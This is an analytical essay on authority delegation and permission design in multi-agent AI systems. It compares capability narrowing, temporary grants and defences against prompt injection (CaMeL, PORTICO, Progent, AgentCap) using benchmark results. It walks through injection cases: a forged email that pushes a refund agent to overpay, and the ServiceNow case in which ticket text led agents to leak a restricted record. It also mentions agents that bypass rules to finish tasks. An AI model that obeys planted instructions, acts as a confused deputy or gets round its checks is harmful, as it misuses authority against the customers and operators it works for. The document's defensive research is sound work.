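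A reference can fix which order a refund is for, but the amount is plain data, which anyone can supply. If the complaints agent holds its own reference to a tool that can refund up to £1,000, a customer without a reference could still get £900 by demanding it in an email, provided the agent complies. A wrapper that caps the refund at the price of the kettle would prevent this, but only if a programmer thinks to write one.

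Hardy preferred capabilities partly because of his experience with real systems. When he last wrote down Tymshare's rules for letting a program open a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He had feared that capabilities would fill the computer's storage, but they replaced so many other mechanisms that his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Adding capabilities to most agent software would carry the same risk, since it runs on ordinary operating systems with ambient authority.

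### Two claims from 2026

Two recent papers on agent security claim that rules about declared or intersected rights provide the guarantees of capability theory. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) covers skills, which are add-ons that third parties write for agents. Under its "no authority amplification" theorem, no skill in a suitably safe environment can acquire more authority than follows from the capabilities it declared.

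The theorem compares a skill with its own declaration, not with its caller, so it is not the narrowing rule. For example, a refund skill may declare access to the payment account when the agent that calls it has none. The theorem holds because the skill stays within its declaration, even though the skill has authority that its caller lacks. Capability systems guarantee that a caller can pass on only what it has, but this limits only A in the formula above. E can still give the callee more authority than its caller.

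Bhardwaj's analysis uses the word "capability" more loosely than Hardy's work does. It sorts access into four levels (none, read, write and admin). A level specifies how much a skill may do, but not on whose behalf it is acting, so a skill with legitimate write access could still be a confused deputy.

On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which implies that it found 250 malicious skills and missed 20. Detection at this level is useful for screening a marketplace, but the benchmark doesn't show how well a runtime would contain the 20 missed skills.

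In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) gives each agent the intersection of the rights held by everyone in its chain of delegation. Tallam says this structurally rules out confused deputies, because a deputy can never have a right that anyone else in the chain lacks.

The claim is correct for Hardy's compiler. The user is part of the chain and has no right to BILL, so the intersection excludes it. But the attacker in a prompt injection is usually not part of the chain. In the shop, the owner delegates to the coordinating agent, which delegates to the complaints agent, and all three may issue refunds of up to £200. A customer whose kettle cost £60 writes an email that persuades the complaints agent to refund £200. The customer has no right to issue refunds, but the intersection still allows £200 because it doesn't take the customer's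 rights into account. The complaints agent has used its rights for someone who lacks them, which makes it a confused deputy.

Tallam makes a more careful claim about prompt injection, which is that the architecture blocks an injected instruction if it requires authority that the chain lacks. The architecture has other controls for some of the remaining cases. For example, it can forbid an agent to send data outside after reading something confidential. Those controls may well stop attacks that the intersection permits, but they are separate from it. Tallam argues for the design's main guarantees without proving them formally, and has tested the core of the policy engine but not a full system with live agents.

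The intersection would also stop Hardy's compiler from writing to STAT. Miller and colleagues make more modest claims for their preferred approach. They say it makes confused deputies easier to avoid and eliminates one common kind, in which an attacker names a resource they have no right to use.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines the two rules. An agent's action needs a capability for the particular resource and must also fall under any ceiling the host has set for the task. A child agent's ceiling cannot be higher than its parent's. An agent that creates an object receives a handle to it, as in Miller and Shapiro's model, so a report written during the task need not appear in the parent's original grant. In tests of the full runtime, Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects (0 of 119) and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119).

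Hardy's compiler could work under such a scheme. The host would set a ceiling that covered writes to STAT but not to BILL, and give only the compiler a reference to STAT. The ceiling would permit the user's program to write statistics, but the program would lack the capability it needed to do so. The ceiling would have to be wide enough for every service the task might call, including those whose powers the user should never exercise directly.

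## The case for specialist agents with authority of their own

If no agent may do more than its caller, the agent at the root must hold every right that any agent below it needs. Supporters of specialist agents object to this and would give each right only to the agent whose job requires it, even if that agent can then do things its caller cannot.

### Thirty rights for one coordinator

One of Bhardwaj's rules requires that when one skill calls another, the called skill's rights be a subset of the caller's. In Bhardwaj's example, a research assistant calls one skill to search the web and another to write files. The research assistant must therefore have the right to do both, even if it does neither itself.

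Suppose the shop grows to a coordinating agent and ten specialists, for refunds, stock, deliveries and so on. Each specialist needs three rights that no other specialist needs. If Rᵢ is the set of rights that specialist i needs, strict narrowing requires

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀ ⊆ B₀

so the coordinating agent's boundary must contain at least thirty rights. Every right now belongs to two agents instead of one. If the shop later puts a layer of managers between the coordinating agent and the specialists, every right will belong to three.

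Giving the coordinating agent all thirty rights is a bad idea because it is often the first to read a customer's message. Planted text that misleads it puts all thirty at risk, compared with only three if the text misleads the refund specialist.

In existing systems, the calling agent could need even more rights. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, has a main loop that passes work to specialists. The project manager has 22 planning tools, the observer has 18 diagnostic tools, the coder has six tools for running code and the communications agent has four for email. Under strict narrowing, the main loop would need the right to use all fifty.

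Without the thirty rights, the coordinating agent would keep much of its authority, because it could ask the specialists to act. The benefit therefore depends on how well the specialists check their callers' requests.

### How OpenSSH split its server

Operating systems offer a precedent called privilege separation. Early versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, handled each connection in a process that kept superuser rights until the connection closed. Those rights allow almost anything on a Unix machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split that process in two. One part, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights, while the other handles all the data from the network. Until the user logs in, the part that handles network data has no special rights and can see only an empty directory.

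When the unprivileged process needs something done that it cannot do itself, it sends the monitor a request. For example, the server has to prove its identity by signing a message with a secret key. The monitor returns the signature, but no request can make it hand over the key. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. After signing, it accepts only a request to check whether a user name is valid, and only then will it check a password. If any other request arrives, the monitor shuts down.

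The monitor starts the unprivileged process with fewer rights than its own, but the process then sends requests back to the monitor, so a weak caller invokes a strong callee. Under strict narrowing, the monitor would lose access to the secret key whenever it received a request to sign, just as the bank's payments object would lose access to its ledger. Java's doPrivileged exists for a similar reason.

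After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without superuser rights. Provos and colleagues estimate that two thirds of new bugs would therefore give an attacker no extra privileges, if bugs are spread evenly through the code. The split would also have limited the damage from several known bugs. One was in another project's compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught it. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

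An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still send requests, so the monitor's safety depends on its checks. Developers are still tightening those checks more than twenty years later. The notes for OpenSSH 10.4 list stricter checks on data that the separated processes pass to each other. In version 10.5, OpenSSH (2026) limited the server to one signature per key when it answers a particular type of request.

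The monitor is a small piece of ordinary code that can check a password against the computer's own records without trusting its caller. A specialist agent run by a language model may accept the coordinating agent's claims without checking them.

### Separating reading from acting

Some agent designs copy OpenSSH's split more closely. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a planner with few rights reads emails, web pages and documents but can only propose actions. A worker with more rights carries them out through a gate that checks each one. The worker never sees the original documents, only labelled summaries or fields taken from them. Hostile text could still get into a summary, but it cannot trigger an effect without passing the gate.

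*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a stricter form, in which the agent with the rights receives untrusted text only as a sealed value, much as a parent agent can in ELBA. This blocks planted instructions, but the agent has to plan before anyone has read the text. In the shop, such an agent could forward a customer's complaint to the right department but could not decide whether the complaint justified a refund.

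### An invoice clerk with its own rights

Probabilistic Agentic Programming, an approach from October 2026, requires each agent to act with its own rights, not its caller's. In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) test it in Touba, a programming language they help develop.

In their main example, an agent called InvoiceDesk receives an invoice number and a second agent, InvoiceClerk, records it with a tool called RegisterInvoice. The desk's code lists the clerk as something it may use, but it does not list the tool. The clerk's code lists the tool, and it names the desk as a permitted caller. Agent a₁ may call agent a₂ only if both sides have agreed:

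a₂ ∈ Uses(a₁) and a₁ ∈ Callers(a₂)

This condition does not compare the two agents' rights, so the clerk can have rights that the desk lacks. The runtime then checks each tool call against the rights of the agent that makes it. If a tool needs memory access M, the call goes ahead only if

M ⊆ T ∩ O

where T is the access that the host has given the tool and O is the access that the active agent declares. The formula contains an intersection, as strict narrowing does, but it leaves out the rights of agents further up the chain. Those rights can neither reduce the clerk's access nor add to it.

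Lo and colleagues ran three enforcement tests, each with a control that differed from it in one respect:

| Test | What the runtime refused | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A | the desk calls RegisterInvoice itself: no entry | the desk calls the clerk: one entry |
| B | a person has approved the write, but the tool lacks write access: no entry | the tool has write access: one entry |
| C | the clerk uses the tool a second time under a limit of one call: only the first entry | the limit is two calls: two entries |

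The controls matter because a runtime that refused everything would also have blocked the forbidden calls. In a variant of test B, the tool needed a secret that the host had granted to the desk but not to the clerk. The runtime refused that call too, so the desk's permission did not substitute for the clerk's.

The researchers wrote the models' replies for these tests in advance, so the tests show how Touba handles a forbidden call, but not how often a real model would attempt one. Lo and colleagues also prove that no tool starts unless every check passes, whatever a model replies. Their proof covers a simplified version of the runtime and assumes that every effect goes through its checks.

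A larger study used seven live models on seven business tasks. With the better of its two interfaces, Touba completed 240 of 245 runs, while LangGraph, the best of three ordinary agent frameworks, completed 236. Touba's rules do not seem to have hindered ordinary work, though only two of the tasks involved more than one agent. The study included no forbidden calls for the runtime to refuse, so the results are not evidence about attacks.

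Test A also reveals a weakness. The runtime stops the desk from registering invoice INV-042 directly, but the desk can still get the same number into the register by passing it to the clerk. If a forged email convinces the desk that the invoice is genuine, the separation does not keep it out. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised coordinator could exploit a specialist in this way, as a confused deputy. They suggest giving specialists narrower interfaces, restricting what each caller may ask for and having the service make its own checks. For example, the shop's refund specialist could look up what the customer paid instead of accepting an amount from the coordinating agent.

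### When a weak agent recruits a stronger one

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) puts a policy gate between the agent that plans an action and the program that carries it out, and has an independent auditor review the log. It cites a warning that this kind of separation fails if agents can route approvals through one another. More generally, an agent with few rights can be dangerous if it is free to find an agent with more rights.

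This happened in a test of Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other records. The Hacker News (2025) reported the case in November, based on research by the security company AppOmni. A user with limited access put instructions in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent categorise that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and got help from a second agent that could edit records. The agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into one that the first user could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on during the test.

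ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who did the research, told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". By default, agents on the same channel belonged to one team and could find each other, often without the customer's staff realising.

The agents ran with the rights of the person who had started the task, so no agent could do more than that person. This is a form of narrowing, but it gave no protection because the person was an administrator. Whether narrowing between the agents would have stopped the attack depends on which agent the runtime treats as the caller. In AppOmni's account, a manager component delegates tasks, and another component searches the team for a suitable agent. If the manager counts as the caller of both agents, its boundary has to cover everything the team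 does, and the edit succeeds. If the categorising agent counts as the caller, the edit fails, as long as that agent has no right to edit records.

Touba would have required the record-editing agent to name the categorising agent as a permitted caller. Lists of permitted callers also reduce the number of relationships to review. In the shop with eleven agents, open discovery allows 110 different calls from one agent to another, compared with ten if only the coordinating agent may call specialists.

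AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action by a powerful tool, such as one that edits records or sends email. It also advises customers to put agents with different tasks in separate teams, so that a misled agent can do only what its own team can do. AppOmni has an interest in publicising such risks because it sells a product that monitors agents, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

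A specialist can also refuse to rely on its caller's claim that an action has been approved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a new authorisation check at every privileged action and warns against treating another agent's output as proof of approval. The shop's refund specialist would then ignore a message from the complaints agent that head office had approved £900, unless it could confirm the approval independently. The paper also recommends narrower permissions at each delegation, so the two controls are meant to complement each other.

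### Passing on a power without being able to use it

Defenders of narrowing can answer the complaint about thirty rights by separating the right to pass on a power from the right to use it. The coordinating agent could then give the refund specialist the right to issue refunds without being able to issue one itself.

Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi worked out this idea for organisations in *Constrained Delegation*. In their example, an organisation hires a contractor to decide which members may read its sensitive documents. The contractor must be able to grant access but must not read the documents itself.

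Their solution attaches a pattern to each grant. Here, the pattern requires the chain of grants to begin with a trusted group at the contractor, continue through any number of the contractor's staff and end with a member of the client organisation. Only the last person in the chain may read the document. Anyone in the chain can narrow the right or the pattern but cannot widen either, and a central server checks every grant. If nobody belongs to both organisations, the contractor's staff cannot give themselves access.

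To apply this to agents, let Uₙ be the rights that agent n may use and Gₙ the rights that it may pass on. The rules are

Uₙ₊₁ ⊆ Gₙ and Gₙ₊₁ ⊆ Gₙ

By the same induction as before, every right that a callee may use lies within G₀, which is what the root may pass on. But neither rule compares Uₙ₊₁ with Uₙ, so a callee may use rights that its caller cannot. For the shop with ten specialists, the three designs compare as follows:

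| Design | Coordinating agent may use | Coordinating agent may pass on | Each specialist may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict narrowing | 30 rights | 30 rights | 3 rights |
| Specialists with rights of their own | none | none | 3 rights |
| Separate rights to use and pass on | none | 30 rights | 3 rights |

The split changes the narrowing rule by letting commit authority grow from one call to the next. The shop's owner can still find the largest possible refund by looking at the root, which is the rule's most useful consequence. On a cautious analysis, authority in Miller and Shapiro's wider sense still does not grow, because an agent that can give someone the right to issue refunds may be able to cause a refund. CapScope's orchestrator is in the same position when it lets the patcher write.

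Letting a coordinating agent delegate a right but not use it fails if the agent can create its own recipient. Bandmann and colleagues point out this problem in SPKI, an older scheme that ties rights to cryptographic keys. Anyone allowed to delegate a right could generate a new key and delegate the right to it. IETF's *SPKI Certificate Theory* devotes a section to whether delegators should also be able to use the rights they delegate, and according to Bandmann and colleagues, SPKI's designers argued that they should.

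Agents can do much the same thing by starting a sub-agent. A misled coordinating agent could write the prompt "refund £200 to this customer", start a new agent with it and give that agent the right to issue refunds. To prevent this, the runtime would have to restrict the thirty rights to a fixed list of specialists whose instructions the coordinating agent cannot change. Even then, the specialists would have to check the coordinating agent's requests.

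Some security designers reject the split. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues state in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that nobody can delegate a permission they don't have. Tallam builds the same principle into the policy system, so no policy can express an increase in rights. An administrator then can't widen a callee's rights by mistake, which could happen if each specialist had its own list.

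*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) takes a middle position. A callee's permissions must stay within its caller's unless an independent authority issues a new grant. In the shop, this authority could be the owner or a payment approval service. The callee can then have permissions its caller lacks, and the records show who granted them.

### Karp's case against blocking delegation

The fixed list of specialists limits who may receive a right. Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation for decades, thinks such limits make systems less secure. His central example, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, is someone who may query and update a database but may not delegate either right. They want to run a query with a program they only half trust. The safe choice would be to give the program only the right to query. Since the system forbids that, they might hand over their own credential,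 which would also let the program update the database in their name.

The ban has given the program wider rights than it needed. It has also made the log less reliable, because the person's actions and the program's look the same in it. If people cannot share a credential, they can relay requests for each other, but this adds delay and also hides who asked. Karp also objects to limits on the length of a chain. A three-step limit that suits a company today may break its service when a partner adds a step for security approval. Springdrift's default limit on delegation depth is three.

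Karp bases the argument on years of consulting and gives no measurements. Bucci and colleagues apply it to AI agents in a draft that Karp edited. They argue that a ban is especially likely to fail with agents, because some have bypassed rules to complete their tasks.

How far the argument applies depends on who holds the credentials. CapScope's agents have no credentials to share, because the harness keeps their permissions. Relaying is still possible, since even if the complaints agent may not pass on its right to issue refunds, it can still issue one when a delivery agent asks. Touba reduces the damage to the records by logging both the caller and the active agent for each delegation.

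Karp would replace the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", and have people explain any exceptions. This may work for employees, who mostly want to follow the rules and can be held responsible if they don't. A request is much weaker for an agent, which may ignore an instruction or follow a planted one. Bucci and colleagues themselves say that an agent can never be the responsible party.

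Karp's argument does not count against narrowing, because the database user gets into trouble when the system won't let them pass on less access than they have. A narrowing runtime can safely let them do so. For a delegator who wants more control, Karp (2026) suggests delegating access to a wrapper that forwards only approved requests. A recipient may share that access, but every request still needs approval.

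## What restriction costs, and the case for temporary grants

Limits that don't fit the work can hinder an agent, as they did Karp's database user. Some tasks fail because the agent lacks a right it turns out to need. If the agent can ask for more rights, somebody has to decide whether to grant each request. Somebody also has to write the policy, and every check takes time. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, a more detailed policy may let more tasks finish but takes longer to write.

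### Why long tasks suffer most

Take an invented task in which each step has a 5% chance of needing a right that nobody foresaw, and a single refusal ends the task. If the steps are independent, the share of tasks that finish is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per step and n is the number of steps. For 20 steps this is 0.95²⁰, so about 36% of tasks finish.

| Steps | Tasks that finish if p is 5% | Tasks that finish if p is 1% |
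|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

For 90% of the 20-step tasks to get through, the policy's author would have to reduce p to about 0.5%, which means foreseeing nine in ten of the rights that the policy now misses. Real tasks probably fail less often than this, because unforeseen needs tend to cluster in a few awkward tasks and an agent may find another way after a refusal. But a policy that works well for short tasks can still fail badly on long ones.

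Now suppose the agent can ask for a missing right and gets it nine times out of ten. The chance of failure falls to 0.5% per step, and 90% of the 20-step tasks finish, but a person or a program has to answer about one request per task.

### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, makes the agent plan before it reads any untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program containing all the tool calls the task may need. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Planted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a tool call.

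In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent calls others. They found that when each agent ran CaMeL separately, text that one agent treated as data could reach the next as part of its instructions. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the callee's planning model cannot read. On AgentDojo's tasks, divided among several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL.

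The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable's row covers only the 45 of 97 tasks that it did not refuse as suspicious. Most failures under CaMeL came from fixing the plan too early. In some tasks, the agent could learn only from a tool's result that it needed to take another action. An ordinary agent would take that action, but a CaMeL agent could not unless its program already included it.

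The two strongest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because their plans covered more possibilities. But the pattern is not entirely consistent. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 8 percentage points and Fable's by 20.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on what data a tool call may use. Such policies may considerably reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) required values such as a payment's recipient and amount to come from trusted fields. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 13–14% of their tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks on newly written cases and retained 27.5% utility. PromptArmor, which screens text for planted instructions, let through 7.5% and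 retained 90%. Many users would prefer PromptArmor's result, although a screening model gives no guarantee against an attack it fails to recognise.

### How PORTICO issues and withdraws a right

An agent could instead start with few rights and receive others when it needs them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. PORTICO is a reference monitor, trusted code outside the model that checks every proposed effect. It works from a task contract that lists the agent's initial rights, the further rights it may request, the events that end each grant and the actions that are always forbidden.

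In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout to src/api.py, and the change also affects src/serialization.py. At the start, the agent can use only the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test. The contract makes the serialization file available on request and forbids access to a file of packaging notes that looks relevant but isn't.

When the agent requests the serialization file, the monitor checks the request against the contract and the current phase of work, without considering the agent's explanation. If a rule matches, the monitor issues handles, such as g0001:r1, each tied to one resource and the effects allowed on it. The request itself does not give the agent access. The handles appear among the agent's options on its next turn, and the agent uses them to read and edit the file.

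The grant ends when the test passes. The handles then disappear from the model's options, and the monitor rejects any later call that uses them. This resembles Redell's switch-off wrapper, except that an event can trigger the switch-off. The event must come from a source the monitor trusts, such as a test it launched itself, the software that manages the workflow, or an authenticated person. The model can't end or extend a grant by writing "subgoal complete". To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a new trusted event.

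Anything the model has already read stays in the conversation after the handle is withdrawn. If the serialization file contained a password, the password would still be there.

### PORTICO's tests

Santos-Grueiro used four suites of tasks:

| Suite | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 scenarios | tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach |
| B | 37 coding tasks | work that often needs a file outside the initial rights |
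| C | 14 coding tasks | legitimate work surrounded by hostile or misleading text |
| D | 14 coding tasks | real Python projects, including Flask and Requests |

The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, which attempted each task in Suites A to C five times and each task in Suite D once. PORTICO ran in two forms, one with only the initial rights and one with grants. The three ordinary baselines were full access, a static allowlist that permitted the same tools and paths for every task, and a sandbox that confined the agent to the project and restricted sensitive files and network access.

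| Result | Full access | Static allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO, initial rights only | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: runs with a forbidden effect | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Suite B: runs completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Suite B: runs that stayed in scope | 92% | 92% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Suite C: runs completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Suite C: runs with a forbidden effect | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

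The same contract defined both what the monitor should block and what the scorer should count as a violation, so the zero violation counts show that the monitor enforced its contracts but not whether the contracts were right.

The completion figures for Suite B are more informative. When authority started narrow and stayed fixed, about four runs in five could not finish, and temporary grants let most of those runs finish. With grants, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the static allowlist. The 185 runs are repeats of 37 tasks, so the gap comes from a few of them. PORTICO completed every repeat of 31 tasks, while the baselines did so for 36.

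Santos-Grueiro also sorted 80 unfinished runs from the main experiments by cause. In 30, the monitor blocked harmless reads or writes near hostile text. In 20, the grant was too narrow. In 15, the agent had no proper way to express the action it needed, and in the other 15, the model behaved erratically. Many of these runs might have finished under a better contract, but someone would have had to write it.

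### What withdrawal stops, and what it costs

To isolate the effect of withdrawing grants, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issues the same grants at the same moments but never ends them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the reason for granting access had passed. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them, although both completed the task every time.

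In six further cases, the model used a handle once for legitimate work and then received a hostile instruction to use it again to write files, change the project's version-control data or send network traffic to an outside host. All six effects happened when the handle was not withdrawn, and none happened under PORTICO. These cases show that attackers can exploit an old grant, but they don't measure how often attackers would do so.

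PORTICO also hides expired handles from the model, but this seems to matter less. A version that kept a broad set of options visible, with the same checks on each call, also stopped all six effects. Hiding the options reduced blocked attempts from 84 to 67 in one set of tasks, but in another, PORTICO had more blocked attempts, 48 against 39.

Every version completed all 14 tasks in Suite D without a forbidden effect, so the suite showed no difference between the designs. In additional tests on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while a version without withdrawal succeeded in all 42. Some grants ended before the agent had finished with the file, and no trusted event could reopen them. Some models also did not request a fresh grant.

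Newer models also varied in how well they performed when they had to request access. In a small test of three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under PORTICO, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. Gemini completed all three with full access but only one when grants never ended, so withdrawing grants probably did not cause its failures.

### Growth under a fixed outer limit

PORTICO's results support the view that authority must be able to grow during a task. A boundary narrow enough for the first step will often block a later one. Widening it to cover every step leaves most rights unused most of the time, and an attacker can misuse them through planted text.

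Defenders of narrowing can accept this, because their rule concerns growth from caller to callee, not growth over time. Let L be an outer limit that a person fixes before the task, and Bₙ(t) the boundary of call n at time t. The rule becomes

Bₙ₊₁(t) ⊆ Bₙ(t) ⊆ L

At every moment, no callee has more authority than its caller and nothing exceeds L, but Bₙ(t) can grow over time. PORTICO stays within such a limit because its contract lists every possible grant in advance. In PORTICO, L is the initial rights plus everything the agent could request, minus whatever is always forbidden.

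The shop could use this to help the customer whose £900 washing machine arrived broken. The owner sets L at refunds of up to £1,000, and both agents start with a limit of £200. When the complaint arrives, a trusted service checks the order and grants the coordinating agent one refund of up to £900 for that machine. The coordinating agent passes the grant to the complaints agent, and the grant expires when the refund is paid or after an hour. If a forged email requests £900 for a kettle, even during that hour, the agents still can't refund more than £200 for it, because the grant covers only the washing machine order.

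This reply is sound, but temporary grants protect less than narrowing alone, because the largest refund the system could pay is now £1,000 instead of £200. The grants limit how long an agent can misuse a right, and often what it can use the right for, but they do not reduce the worst case below L. If the service that issues grants issues them too readily, a misled agent could collect one after another. The 20-step calculation still applies to any need outside L. A very wide L would let nearly every task finish but would offer little protection.

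### When nobody can list the grants in advance

An agent sometimes cannot tell what a task requires until it has read something. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate instructions and the attack both reach the agent as text from a tool, so a rule that trusted or rejected all such text would get one of them wrong.

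Progent has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request and propose updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding Slack needs approval, but later restricting messages to the user's own Slack account does not. Even if planted text influences the model that writes the policies, any attempt to add a right still triggers a request for approval.

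Only 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests were expansions. They compared several ways of handling updates, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatic approval did better than a fixed policy, presumably because the updates that narrowed the policy outweighed the risky expansions. It also completed more tasks than the fixed policy, though refusing every expansion stopped slightly more attacks than approving them all. The 0% depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness and would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add an attacker's address to a list. The average user may not read requests that carefully.

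### How carefully people read approval requests

Most people apparently approve some actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often do this for at least one type of action. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

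Being careful in other parts of the job made little difference to how closely developers checked the actions they approved. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approve some type of action without a close look. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among the rest. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and click through more requests. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

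According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this alone does not prove carelessness. But Hyrax, a website that covered the change, reports that in a test with dangerous commands, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product that replaces these prompts, so it has a commercial reason to favour fewer of them, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

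*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Even an attentive user can miss the danger in some of these requests. For example, running "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

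Approval fatigue also affects grants that are meant to last. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may be tired. If a product turns a tenth hurried click into "always allow", it creates permanent authority from a decision the user barely considered. A grant that expires limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

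Users may also review temporary grants more carefully than single actions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of individual prompts, and a grant for a whole subtask is closer to a plan. But users also reject plans because they would like a different approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Rules in place of reviewers: AgentCap

A designer who does not trust tired reviewers can put the decisions into rules. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this with short-lived permits. For every tool call, the agent requests a permit and states its purpose. AgentCap issues one only if the policy allows that purpose, the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and the new permit would not create a forbidden combination of rights. In the paper's banking policy, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and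 the agent must first obtain the right to check the balance.

AgentCap also checks where protected values came from. A payment's recipient must appear in trusted context, such as the user's request, so an account number found only in a planted message fails the check. An agent can delegate a permit to another agent in the same session. The delegated permit covers the same action and resource, its budget and lifetime cannot grow, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

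Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Loss on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
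| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

These costs are moderate, and under attack the agents completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap as without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted the agent's written reply instead of a tool, or used a value or data field that the policy did not cover.

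Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o. It completed 68.0% of tasks without an attack and 59.6% under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% for AgentCap. Progent did better in Shi and colleagues' own tests, where its utility stayed close to that of an unprotected agent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's generated policies often allowed only the values that the policy-writing model anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values, which is the same problem as in the 20-step calculation.

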